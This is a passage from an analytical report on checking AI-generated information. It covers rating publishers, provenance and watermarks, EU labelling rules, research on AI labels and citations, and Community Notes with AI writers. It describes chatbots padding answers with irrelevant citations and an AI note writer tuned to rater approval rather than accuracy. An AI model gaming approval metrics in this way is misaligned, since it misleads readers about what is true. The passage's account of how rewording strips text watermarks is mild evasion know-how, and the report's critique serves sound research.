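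Errors by the AI judge would also distort the scores. If it misjudged a tenth of all claims at random, a person who was right 95% of the time would score 86%, and one who was right 70% of the time would score 66%. The first person would still rank higher, but would look much less reliable than they were. The judge's errors might not be random, either. If it credited impossible statistics the way the models in Pradhan and Goley's experiment did, people who invented precise numbers would get better records than they deserved.

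Forethought expects the social problems to be harder than the technical ones. People might not care enough to use the tool, and those with bad records would have a reason to discredit it, set up rival tools or sue. Forethought's main answer is to let people inspect the method.

### Who rates the raters?

The media-rating company NewsGuard gave Newsmax's website 20 points out of 100, and Newsmax has since urged Republican lawmakers and regulators to act against NewsGuard, according to NewsGuard's account in WTOP News' *A media-rating company says a Trump agency is threatening its livelihood* (2026). A Newsmax spokesman said that NewsGuard's co-founder Steven Brill was a Democratic activist and donor who had set out to deprive conservative media of advertising. The other co-founder, Gordon Crovitz, is a former publisher of the Wall Street Journal.

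In May 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, demanded NewsGuard's records back to its founding in 2018. The FTC accused NewsGuard of trying to suppress conservative speech. NewsGuard handed over more than 40,000 pages, then sued the agency in February 2026, arguing that the government was punishing it for its opinions about news sources. The FTC called NewsGuard's accusations "untethered from both law and fact", WTOP News reported.

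Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Drops NewsGuard Probe After Yearlong Dispute* (2026) reports that NewsGuard answers the charge of censorship by saying it blocks nothing and only gives its customers an analysis. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026), an opinion piece, defends the ratings as protected speech. Both points concern NewsGuard's right to publish its ratings, which it could have even if they were biased. A low rating can also cost a site money without blocking it, because companies that place ads use the scores to decide which sites to avoid.

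The FTC withdrew its demand on 17 April 2026, but the lawsuit continued. In August the agency told a federal appeals court that NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm from either the withdrawn demand or the terms of a merger settlement in the advertising industry (Perlman, *FTC Tells DC Circ. No Harm From Dropped NewsGuard Probe*, 2026). On 6 October the judges asked NewsGuard's lawyer what harm the investigation and the settlement had caused (Perlman, *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*, 2026). The case, still open at that point, concerns whether the government retaliated, so even a final ruling wouldn't settle whether the ratings are fair.

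Evidence on fairness has to come from the ratings themselves. MIT News reports Pennycook and Rand's argument that fact-checkers can't be strongly biased if a politically balanced crowd agrees with them. The six sets of ratings that Lin and colleagues compared are also evidence against the idea that NewsGuard's ratings simply reflect its founders' politics. But two sets of ratings can be highly correlated even if one is moderately biased. Suppose half of all sites are conservative and no worse than the rest, fair scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, and a rater takes 15 points off every conservative site. The biased scores would still have a correlation of about 0.96 with the fair ones, but a conservative site that deserved 70 points would fall below the cut-off of 60.

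A direct test would give reviewers of different political views the same articles, with the names removed, and check whether they agreed on each criterion. NewsGuard explains every score in writing and asks publishers for comment before it fails them on any criterion, so outsiders can dispute a single rating, but they have more trouble checking for a pattern across thousands of sites. NewsGuard let Lin and colleagues publish only five of its scores as examples, and they had to leave its ratings out of their combined public list.

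## Do citations and provenance records show whether a claim is true?

A publisher's good rating helps readers only if the claim they are reading came from that publisher. When Gemini presented a satirist's lines about Elon Musk as fact, no rating of Radio France or the Telegraph would have exposed the mistake. Readers needed to know where the lines came from and what they meant in their original context.

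A provenance record describes where content or a claim came from and how it changed. It can show who or what made a file, where a claim came from, and whether that origin supports the claim. For the Musk answer, it would show that Gemini wrote the answer, that the claim came from a satirical radio segment, and that the segment doesn't support it. Only support bears directly on truth, because people and machines both produce true and false statements, and a claim can link to a respectable page that doesn't back it up. Even a page that does support the claim may be wrong.

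Engineers and lawmakers have mostly worked on the question of who made the file, which is the easiest for a machine to record.

### Signed metadata and watermarks

Content Credentials are records attached to images, videos and sound files under a standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026), a Hungarian news article, compares them to a birth certificate. An AI image generator that follows the standard writes a statement about which tool made the image. It then computes a hash, a string of characters that changes if anyone alters the image, and signs the statement and the hash with a secret cryptographic key. A checking program recomputes the hash and confirms the signature with a matching public key. Editing software that supports the standard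 adds another signed statement when someone changes the image.

A valid signature on a provenance record shows who vouched for the record and that nobody has changed the file since. It can't show that the scene was real, because a camera will also sign a photograph of a staged event. The record is also easy to lose by accident. A screenshot makes a new file without it, and a website that compresses or converts uploads may discard it.

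Watermarks are harder to lose because they are part of the content. Google DeepMind's SynthID changes an image's pixels or a recording's frequencies in ways that people can't perceive but a detector can find. According to Infostart, detectors can still recognise such marks after someone crops, resizes, compresses or screenshots the image.

A text watermark is a pattern in the choice of words. When several next words would do equally well, the model uses a secret key to lean towards some of them. In a simple version, the key selects a random half of the possible words at each step, and the model favours those. Ordinary text would then contain about 50% favoured words, and marked text might contain 60%. In a 200-word answer, that means 120 favoured words instead of 100. Fewer than 1 in 300 ordinary texts of that length would reach 120 by chance, so a count that high is good evidence of a watermark.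 In a 20-word answer, 60% is 12 words, which a quarter of ordinary texts would reach by chance.

Rewriting quickly weakens the pattern. If an editor's changes reduced the share of favoured words in the 200-word answer to 55%, about one in eleven ordinary texts would score at least as high. Infostart reports that the mark effectively disappears if someone rewords the sentences a little, translates the text into English and back, or runs it through an open model on their own computer.

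A missing AI mark is weak evidence that a person made something. Suppose half of the images on a website come from AI, and a detector finds marks on 60% of those and on none of the others. Out of 100 images, 30 have a detected mark and 70 don't. Of those 70, 20 come from AI, so an image without a detected mark still has a 29% chance of being AI-generated. A real photograph can also mislead, as when someone posts a picture of an old flood as news of a current one.

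A reader who finds a watermark learns more about the text's origin but still little about its accuracy. A watermark on the Pennsylvania chatbot's answer would confirm that Gemini wrote it, which the voter already knew. It would be more useful to a neighbour who found the same text on a community website that didn't mention a chatbot, if nobody had reworded the text and the neighbour had access to a detector.

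### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act makes marking compulsory. Most of its duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, under a July regulation that amended the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The table follows *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026), a guide by the law firm Loyens & Loeff. Providers are the companies that offer AI systems, and deployers are those that use them.

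| Who | Duty | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of systems new to the market from 2 August 2026 | Machine-readable marks on AI-generated or altered audio, images, video and text | 2 August 2026 |
| Providers of older systems | The same | 2 December 2026 |
| Deployers who publish deepfakes | Disclosure that the content is artificial | 2 August 2026 |
| Deployers who publish AI text on matters of public interest | Disclosure, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it | 2 August 2026 |

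Providers can choose how to mark AI-generated output. Geekweek's *Unia rozszerza zakazy dla AI. Gigantyczne kary za łamanie przepisów*, a Polish news article, lists exemptions for spelling correction and basic photo editing, source code, and communication between computer systems. Nobody has to mark material generated before 2 August. A provider that fails to mark its output can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

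The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives companies a voluntary way to comply. It covers marking and detection, and includes an optional EU icon for visible labels. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have formally accepted the code as adequate. Under the code, marks should be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible", which leaves a lot of leeway for text. Some companies have nevertheless made plans for text. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic had set out by August how it would mark Claude's writing.

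Article 50 of the EU AI Act covers the origin of content, so it requires a mark on a correct AI summary but not on a false article written by a human. The exemption for edited text comes closest to a rule about accuracy, since a named publisher who is responsible for an article has a reason to check it. But the exemption also means that an article with no visible label may legally have started as a chatbot's draft.

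### Labels and belief

Most of the marks that Article 50 requires are invisible, but readers will see the labels on deepfakes and some news. Whether an "AI-generated" label improves their judgment depends on whether AI content is less accurate than other content. If one in ten AI posts and one in ten human posts are false, a label that makes readers doubt AI posts will make them doubt nine true posts for every false one.

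Experiments disagree about how much doubt an AI label causes. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a survey experiment on a representative sample of UK adults, half of whom saw an article with an AI label. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy. But in *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024), 1,641 participants rated human-written news, travel, health and joke texts that the researchers attributed to a person, a person with AI help, or an AI. Attributing a text to AI didn't change how trustworthy it seemed, though it lowered participants' satisfaction and their opinion of the creator's qualifications.

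Labels seem to affect persuasion even less. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. The message was about equally persuasive in all three groups. This fits the experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which people were persuaded mostly by an adviser's arguments. People may say they trust a text less and still find its reasoning convincing.

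Labels can lower trust in good content. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 preregistered experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust even among people who already suspected it. It also describes an older experiment in which readers preferred news articles labelled as written by a human to identical articles labelled as written by a computer. In some cases, readers who didn't know who wrote the articles had rated the computer-written ones as more credible.

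Some tests of image labels couldn't detect this side effect. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) points out that one earlier study used only AI images that were also misleading. The labels seemed to work because they reduced belief in those images, but they might also have reduced belief in a true report with a harmless AI illustration. The study also couldn't show how labeling affects belief in a false story with a real photograph, which would carry no label.

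The worry about unlabelled content comes from fact-checking research, which found that when only some items carry a warning, people find the others more credible. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persisted even after researchers explained the labelling policy to participants. Those warnings were about credibility, though, and a label about origin might work differently.

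People seem to interpret an AI label by comparing it with what surrounds it. Jakesch and colleagues showed people Airbnb profiles written by humans and told some participants that an AI had written them. This lowered trust only when participants believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles. The web will be such a mixture under Article 50, because older material and reworded text will lack marks. If readers take a missing label as a sign of quality, people who remove marks will benefit.

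The wording of a label matters too. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* reviews research in which people correctly understood "AI Generated" to describe how the content was made, but took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that it was intentionally misleading. A publisher who, out of caution, used either of those two labels on an accurate illustration would tell readers that it was deceptive.

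### Do citations earn the trust they attract?

A citation can do more than a label because it names a page that the reader can open. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested how much a citation's effect on trust depends on what the page contains. The 303 participants each asked ten questions on any topic. ChatGPT answered in up to three sentences, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each group saw answers with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were the top Google results for the text of the answer, while others got links from earlier participants' questions.

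None of these links showed where the answer had come from. The researchers found even the relevant pages after ChatGPT had finished writing, although a reader would naturally have taken them for ChatGPT's sources.

Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, and the difference between one and five was not significant. After adjusting for age, politics and other characteristics, Ding and colleagues estimated that citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and that this gain was 0.27 points smaller when the citations were random. By that estimate, random citations still raised trust by about 0.1 points compared with no citations.

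According to the abstract, citations raised trust even when they were random, but the evidence for this is thin. The paper's only direct comparison between random citations and none is limited to answers whose citations people had checked, and it found no significant difference (7.55 against 7.73). The analysis also treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten and some people rate everything highly. If such consistent differences between people accounted for 40% of the variation in ratings (a hypothetical figure), the margin of error would roughly double, and even the gap between no citations and one would no longer be significant. The safer conclusion is that citations raise trust slightly and that their relevance accounts for much of the increase.

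Participants checked the citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or about one in ten. Holding the mouse over a number to reveal a web address counted as checking. Reading the page takes much more effort, so participants probably compared even fewer answers with a source. Showing more citations led more people to check. Of those who saw five per answer, 58% checked at least once, compared with 25% of those who saw one.

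People who checked citations reported less trust. Ding and colleagues interpret this as sceptics being more likely to check, which would make low trust more a cause of checking than a result of it. When participants checked a random citation, their trust in the chatbot's later answers didn't fall significantly. The numbers are small, but Jones and colleagues' students reacted similarly to a bad adviser when they got no feedback.

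A larger set of votes shows a similar pattern. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes between March and May 2025 from people comparing answers from two unnamed AI systems that search the web. They added features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry model that Arena uses for its rankings, to see which were associated with winning. Answers with more citations tended to win (coefficient 0.209). If this is an ordinary log-odds coefficient, an answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival would win about 55% of otherwise even contests. Longer answers also tended to win, and the association was stronger (0.334).

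The researchers then used an AI pipeline to classify each cited page in about 800 conversations as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. The coefficient was 0.285 for the number of supporting citations and 0.273 for the number of irrelevant ones. Either would raise a response's chance of winning an even contest from 50% to about 57%, so voters appear to have rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones.

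Voters may be less careless than the near tie suggests. Longer answers have room for more citations of both kinds, and voters may have liked the length or detail rather than the citations. Pipeline errors would also make the two numbers more alike, because some citations labelled "irrelevant" would really have been supporting ones. Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational and call for controlled experiments. Still, nothing in the votes suggests that users noticeably penalise a developer for padding answers with links.

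Voters also favoured answers that cited technology sites, community platforms such as Substack, and social media, and disfavoured those that cited Wikipedia. Some of this may be sensible, because in the losing answers that the researchers inspected, the Wikipedia articles were often too long and general for the question, or out of date for something like a sports result. But these preferences don't closely match source-reliability scores, and a developer who followed the votes would produce a system that cites more social media.

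### Well-cited errors

In Forum AI's May 2026 study, the answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain hidden errors. The company asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about politics, health care, foreign affairs and other news topics. The Straits Times reported that the chatbots cited state-controlled outlets, such as China's Global Times or Russia's RT, in 35% of answers about foreign policy. ChatGPT did so in 51% of its answers and Grok in 44%.

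The figure for state media combines answers that quoted it appropriately with answers that relied on it for disputed facts, and only the second kind is a failure of sourcing. An answer about Beijing's position on Taiwan, for example, might properly quote the Global Times, as long as it tells the reader who owns the paper.

The finding on buried errors might be explained by the number of claims in an answer rather than by bad citations. Answers with many citations probably make many claims. If each claim has a 3% chance of being wrong, an answer with five claims has a 14% chance of containing an error, and one with 20 claims has a 46% chance. The longer answer would look more scholarly but be more likely to contain an error, even though each claim was just as reliable. Counting errors per claim would distinguish between the two explanations.

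Foreign policy experts helped Forum AI build the model that graded the answers, but the company benefits when people worry about chatbots' accuracy. Anthropic responded that it would welcome a chance to review the underlying data. The 35% figure is the more reliable of the two findings, since spotting a link to RT takes much less judgment than spotting a buried error.

### Checking citations automatically

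Citation support means that the cited page backs the sentence attached to it. The European broadcasters' figure of 31% for significant sourcing problems is only a rough guide to how often citations lack this support. It includes missing sources as well as misleading ones, so the share of answers with a link that seriously failed to back the text was probably smaller.

If readers open so few links, software could check the citations for them. The pipeline in *Search Arena*, for example, splits an answer into claim-citation pairs, downloads each cited page, and asks a language model whether the page supports the claim. Miroyan and colleagues ran it on only about 800 of their 24,069 conversations because web pages were hard to download and the model calls were expensive. A sample that size is enough to audit a product, but it is far from checking every answer before the reader sees it.

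An automatic checker would also make mistakes. Suppose 80 of an assistant's 100 citations support their claims and 20 don't, and the checker judges 90% of each group correctly. It would flag 18 of the bad citations and 8 of the good ones, so almost a third of its warnings would be false. It would pass 72 good citations and 2 bad ones, so 97% of the citations it passed would support their claims, compared with 80% before checking. These results depend heavily on the 90% figure, which is invented. A developer would have to measure the checker's real accuracy against human judgments, separately for medical papers, court rulings and news.

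Support still has to be combined with the accuracy of the source. If s is the chance that the page supports the claim, r the chance that a supported claim is true, and u the chance that an unsupported one is true anyway, then

chance that the claim is true = s × r + (1 − s) × u

If the cited source supports the claim 97% of the time (s), and claims are true 90% of the time when supported (r) and 50% of the time when not (u), the claim has an 89% chance of being true. Perfect citation support would raise this only to 90%. If the chatbot had taken its wrong ballot deadline from a news site that printed the wrong date, a citation checker would have approved the link, and the voter would have had one more reason to believe the answer.

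### Following a claim to its evidence

Catching that error would require finding out where the news site got its date. Forethought, which also proposed the track records for public figures, has sketched a system called provenance tracing that would do this. It would split documents into single claims and label each as new or borrowed, and as a matter of fact or opinion. It would then follow citations back from page to page and estimate likely connections where an author cited nothing. It would score each claim by the quality of the sources along the chain, checking for conflicts of interest and circular citations. Public databases would store the results, and readers could see the whole tree of sources by hovering over a sentence.

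For the ballot deadline, such a tree might show that three news sites had copied their date from a fourth, which had taken it from the county's calendar for an earlier election. That would reveal the cause of the error and show that a system weighing the sources should count the four sites as one source.

Forethought sees no clear technical obstacle to building this with late-2025 AI, but warns that errors accumulate as a model works through a chain. If the model judged each link correctly 95% of the time, it would get every link right in only 77% of five-link chains and 60% of ten-link chains. A wrong link near the start could attach a false claim to an excellent source. The tree would then look more convincing than a bare citation, and few readers would check its links.

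Cost is another limit. Forethought estimates that a related tool, which would check everything a person reads for misused citations and misleading rhetoric, would cost at least a dollar per hour of reading, and possibly tens or hundreds of dollars. Storing results for widely cited documents would spread that cost. Forethought also expects the full system to be hard to start because it would be most useful at a large scale, and suggests building smaller parts first. One is a "does the paper actually say that?" button, which shows the claim next to the relevant quotation.

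With that button, readers would still judge the claim themselves, but they would only have to compare two passages instead of searching a whole paper. It would also be easier to get people to trust the button than the full system, because whether a passage contains a claim is mostly an objective matter, while a credibility score for a whole chain raises the same disputes over fairness as NewsGuard's ratings.

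Some AI answers have no sources to trace, because the model wrote them from its training without looking anything up. Forethought would treat these as weak sources, which could push developers to produce answers that outsiders can audit. This would work only if the penalty affected what users or other software chose. Voters in *Search Arena* rewarded visible links almost regardless of what the pages contained, so a developer who cared only about their votes could add links without making the answers easier to verify.

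## Do readers' error reports and ratings get AI-written text corrected?

The hardest part of correcting a chatbot's error is finding it, for example by opening a link in the answer and seeing that the page gives a different date. The reader can then press the thumbs-down button and perhaps type a comment. Whether the answer changes depends on what the company does with that report, and the reader seldom finds out.

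### From the button to a changed answer

To act on a complaint about the Pennsylvania ballot deadline, an employee or a program would need the question, the answer, the date and the pages the chatbot had looked up, not just a thumbs-down. The cause of the error determines which repair will work and how many other answers that repair will improve.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact found that chatbots' errors have very different causes in a test published as *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. According to TRT Haber's Turkish news article *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, Full Fact asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The answers were usually right. But on 4 August, Gemini gave 12,210 as the number of people who had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of the year. It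 had subtracted July's arrivals (2,316) from the total up to 1 August (14,526), so the figure still included the arrivals of 1 August. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Several chatbots gave £8.86 for a weekly payment to asylum seekers that had changed to £9.95 in June 2025.

A developer could correct Gemini's boat figure by hand, but that would fix only one answer. Making the model handle date ranges properly would also improve many answers that nobody had reported. DeepSeek's mistake needs a different fix, such as requiring the chatbot to look up who currently holds an office.

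Blocking a bad source can fail too. The Decoder reported that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the pro-Russian Pravda network's websites in March 2025, but then cited the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform.

DuckDuckGo says it continuously fixes the answers users flag. Outsiders mostly see only the result of such fixes, so the claim is hard to judge without knowing how many reports the company receives, what share of them are right and how long a fix takes. Even those numbers would cover only the errors that readers notice.

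Professional fact checks avoid that problem, because a journalist has established the truth and published it where a search can find it. But AI tools don't always use them. Full Fact (2026) reported in August that several models had given it misinformation about false claims and fake content circulating online, both before and after it had written about them, on subjects including wars, royal quarrels and AI-generated images. In the Texas Senate case, by contrast, the tools began citing fact-checkers once several had covered the story. One article may not be enough, because the system has to find it, match it to the user's question, and give it more weight than all the pages that repeat the claim.

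An answer can also seem to have been corrected when it has only changed by chance. Full Fact asked several chatbots each day when England last won a major football trophy, and the same model would answer 2025 (correctly) on some days and 2022 on others. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong answer on 40% of days. If a journalist publishes a fact check of the mistake and asks once more, there is a 60% chance that the chatbot will be right even if nothing has changed. To show that a fact check worked, someone would have to ask many times before and after it appeared, and also ask about similar claims that nobody had checked.

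### Who gets to make the correction?

A Wikipedia reader who finds a wrong date can usually correct it immediately instead of reporting it, and other editors can see the change in the article's public history and reverse it. In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia with articles written by its Grok model. Readers can suggest edits, but Grok accepts or rejects them.

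An AI reviewer can process far more suggestions than volunteers can, but Grok reviews corrections to text it wrote itself. If it got a date wrong because it misread a source, it may well misread the source again when a reader objects, and reject the correction. Wikipedia's editors can also share a mistake or never look at an obscure article, but a reader who disagrees can at least argue the point in public with someone other than the original writer.

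A fair comparison of how well Grokipedia and Wikipedia correct errors would start from a list of known errors on both sites and count how many remained a month after somebody reported them. The share of edits each site accepts wouldn't show which one corrects errors better. Grokipedia could accept 90% of suggestions because most of them fix spelling, and an edit could survive on Wikipedia because nobody checked it.

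### How Community Notes decides

The social network X, which belongs to the same company as Grok, gives outsiders much more to study through its Community Notes, short corrections that appear below posts, usually with a source. Volunteers propose notes and rate each other's proposals. Since September 2025, X has also let AI programs propose notes, but people still rate them. X publishes the notes, the ratings and the program that scores them.

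In the first trial, in 2021, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful", as members of the team recall in an interview (Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, in *The Making of Community Notes*). A large enough group with the same politics could satisfy that rule by itself. X replaced it with a bridging algorithm, a scoring method that favours notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree. It treats each rating as a sum:

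rating = baseline + rater leniency + note helpfulness + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The baseline is the general level of ratings, and leniency is how generous a particular rater tends to be. The program fits the values to all the ratings at once. It infers viewpoints from who has agreed with whom, without being given anyone's politics, though in practice negative values correspond to the left and positive ones to the right. If a rater's and a note's values have the same sign, the last term is positive, so the model already predicts a good rating, which then adds little to the note's score.

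In this invented example, the baseline is 0.5, every rater has a leniency of zero, and viewpoints are −1 for raters on the left and +1 for those on the right.

| | "Helpful" from the left | "Helpful" from the right | Overall | Note helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0 |
| Note B | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 70% | 0.2 |

A viewpoint of −0.5 accounts for all of note A's ratings, because the formula then predicts 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for raters on the left and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for raters on the right. Note A's helpfulness score is therefore 0. Note B has no political slant, so the full 0.2 by which its average exceeds the baseline counts as helpfulness, and it scores higher than note A despite being less popular.

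The program also pulls every note's helpfulness towards zero, and the pull has more effect when a note has few ratings. If the other terms stay fixed and a note's n ratings exceed what those terms predict by m on average, its score is roughly

helpfulness = n × m / (n + λ)

where λ is the strength of the pull. With m at 0.6 and λ at 5 (both invented), five ratings would give a score of 0.30 and 20 would give 0.48. If X required 0.40, the note would need ten ratings to appear. This stops a handful of enthusiasts from publishing a note, but it also keeps good notes hidden when few people rate them.

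Jay Baxter, a machine learning engineer at X, argues in the interview that the method produces very accurate notes because people who have disagreed substantially tend to agree on a note only when it is accurate. This is plausible for political claims, where the side that dislikes a note has a motive to look for mistakes. But the formula doesn't measure accuracy directly. If a note gives the wrong year for a photograph of a flood and neither side has reason to doubt it, both may rate it helpful, which raises its score. Clear writing, a calm tone and respectable links also raise the score, so bridging can only remove errors that at least one side notices.

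### How raters judge AI notes

Overall, AI-written Community Notes on X have done better than human-written ones. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), by the think tank R Street Institute, analyses public data from September 2025 to March 2026 and covers 31,464 notes from 24 AI accounts. Of these, 18.0% reached helpful status, which means that X showed them to everyone, compared with 8.9% of human notes.

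The order reversed in a comparison of AI and human notes on the same posts. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) of MIT ran their own AI note writer on X for three months from November 2025. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. Of the AI notes, 13.07% reached helpful status, compared with 18.02% of the human notes.

The choice of posts probably explains much of the disagreement. AI writers can write only about posts that users have already flagged, while people can write about any post, including those that hardly anyone will see. Human notes did about twice as well on the posts in Li and Bakker's study as across the whole system. Some of the AI advantage in R Street's figures may therefore come from easier or more visible posts.

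Li and Bakker's raw comparison is biased the other way, against the AI notes. Their program had to wait for users to flag a post, so people usually wrote their notes first. On the 814 posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes were older than the AI note. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings and AI notes 22, so the pull towards zero hurt the AI notes more.

To get around this, Li and Bakker analysed the 108,169 individual ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral and left-leaning raters each scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes. Among right-leaning raters the estimated advantage was only about 0.01, which could easily be chance. This smaller number matters most in a system that requires agreement between the two sides. The paper's summary describes more positive ratings "across raters with different political viewpoints", which is true of the averages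 but makes the result sound more even than it was.

They also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes then averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18, a statistically significant difference. Only 2.40% of AI notes and 1.89% of human notes would have reached helpful status, because each note now had only about eight ratings. The difference between these shares was not statistically significant. This comparison controls for differences in audience but not for reading order. Someone who had just learned the facts from a human note might find the AI note more convincing, or redundant.

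In Li and Bakker's data, raters credited the AI notes with more neutral language and better sources, which helps explain the scores. The R Street Institute found that every AI note contained a link, compared with 87.8% of human notes, and that the AI writers often cited Reuters, the BBC and fact-checking sites such as Snopes. Automated correction on X therefore depends on journalists' work, which some chatbots failed to pick up in Full Fact's test.

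The most common complaint about AI notes was that the post didn't need one. Raters gave this reason in 50.6% of their "not helpful" ratings of AI notes, compared with 42.4% for human notes. Even an accurate note can be unnecessary. In one case, an AI writer correctly identified where a meme character came from, but the post was a joke.

R Street also proposes judging notes only by those that received a verdict. By that measure, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes succeeded. It projects that if people rated all 7,040 AI notes that have too few ratings, there would be about 6,193 more notes rated helpful. That is too optimistic. A note may have few ratings because readers found it dull or pointless, so these notes are probably worse on average than the ones that got a verdict.

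### What happens when readers suggest changes

Ratings show that an AI-written note failed but not how to fix it. In February 2026 X introduced collaborative notes, which let contributors suggest changes in their own words. When an experienced contributor flags a post, Grok drafts a note. Others rate the draft and comment on it, and Grok decides whether to write a new version. X tells contributors whether Grok used their suggestions, while most chatbot users learn less about what happened to their reports.

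De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied all 19,146 versions of these notes written up to 5 May 2026, on 10,600 posts, along with 211,850 ratings and suggestions. They used an AI model to sort the suggestions by purpose. About 40% challenged a factual claim, 21% concerned whether the post needed a note at all, and 16% asked for more context. Almost half of the suggestions included neither a link nor a claim that could be proved wrong.

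Grok used 37.7% of the suggestions that criticised a source and 31.3% of those about wording or format. It used only 1.2% of those expressing a moral or personal opinion and 4% of those objecting to AI writing notes. The paper's summary gives a different ranking, with factual corrections and added context as the most likely to succeed. The percentages also depend on another AI model's judgment of whether each suggestion had made it into the new text. Still, specific and checkable complaints were used more often than opinions, as one would hope.

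Later versions scored higher than first drafts, and notes with more revisions improved more. Readers' suggestions are a likely reason, but Grok also reconsiders the facts whenever it revises a note, and a news story may have become clearer in the meantime. De and colleagues analyzed which suggestions went with the largest gains using only 285 revisions, all of which had used at least one suggestion, so this analysis can't show how much Grok would have improved a draft without help. Notes that started with low scores also gained the most, which would happen to some extent by chance.

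Despite the revisions, only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes over the same period. If the 1.8% counts each version separately, at most about 3% of the posts received a helpful note. The main obstacle seems to be a shortage of ratings. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human notes. Revision can improve a note but make it less likely to appear, because each new version starts without the old ratings and only 41% of the people who rated a first version returned to rate the second.

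De and colleagues suggest carrying some of the old ratings over to the new version, using people who rated both to estimate how much opinion has shifted. They also found that 76.5% of the posts with a collaborative note had no other note, so the low success rate may partly reflect difficult or neglected posts. Most of the suggestions came from experienced contributors with stronger political leanings than other raters, so the feedback that shaped these notes didn't represent ordinary readers.

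### A writer built to be rated helpful

A single AI program now writes most of the notes that X's users see. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes this program, the Community Writer, which X's team built and runs. In June 2026 it produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that reached helpful status, while using only 22% of the ratings. It uses the same public interface as other AI writers and has no role in deciding which notes appear.

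X limits how many notes an AI writer may submit each day according to its hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful notes − unhelpful notes) / all notes counted

The hit rate leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. A writer with 12 helpful notes, 2 unhelpful ones and 86 undecided has a hit rate of 10% and may submit 50 notes a day. With 22 helpful, 2 unhelpful and 76 undecided, its hit rate is 20% and it may submit 500. The rule makes good use of volunteers' time by stopping bots from flooding them with notes they don't want, but it rewards a false note as much as a true one if raters like both equally.

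The Community Writer follows the ratings at almost every stage:

- A model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a helpful note, and the program drops many of the others.
- Two versions of Grok research each post and write drafts. X trained one of them on what people had found helpful in the past.
- Other models choose the best draft and reject those that raters would probably dislike.
- After submission, the program watches the ratings and deletes notes that seem likely to fail.

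The writing models search the web for evidence and can decline to write if they can't find good sources. One check also compares images in the post with screenshots of the cited pages. But to be allowed to publish, an AI writer mainly has to show that its links open, that its notes aren't abusive, and that they resemble notes people have found helpful.

The studies with encouraging results about AI notes, by Li and Bakker, R Street, De and colleagues, and Miller and colleagues, all measure success by what raters thought. The main objection to these results is that once a program has learned what raters like, it should score well whether it has become more accurate or merely better at sounding neutral and well sourced.

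The best evidence on the other side is a 2024 study by Allen and colleagues in the medical journal JAMA. Miller and colleagues report that 97% of the notes it examined about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. The study checked notes against the facts, and it supports Baxter's argument that agreement between opponents tends to produce accurate notes. But those notes were written before X admitted AI writers, on a subject with a large body of authoritative research, so we can't assume the result holds for breaking news or for a program trained on the ratings.

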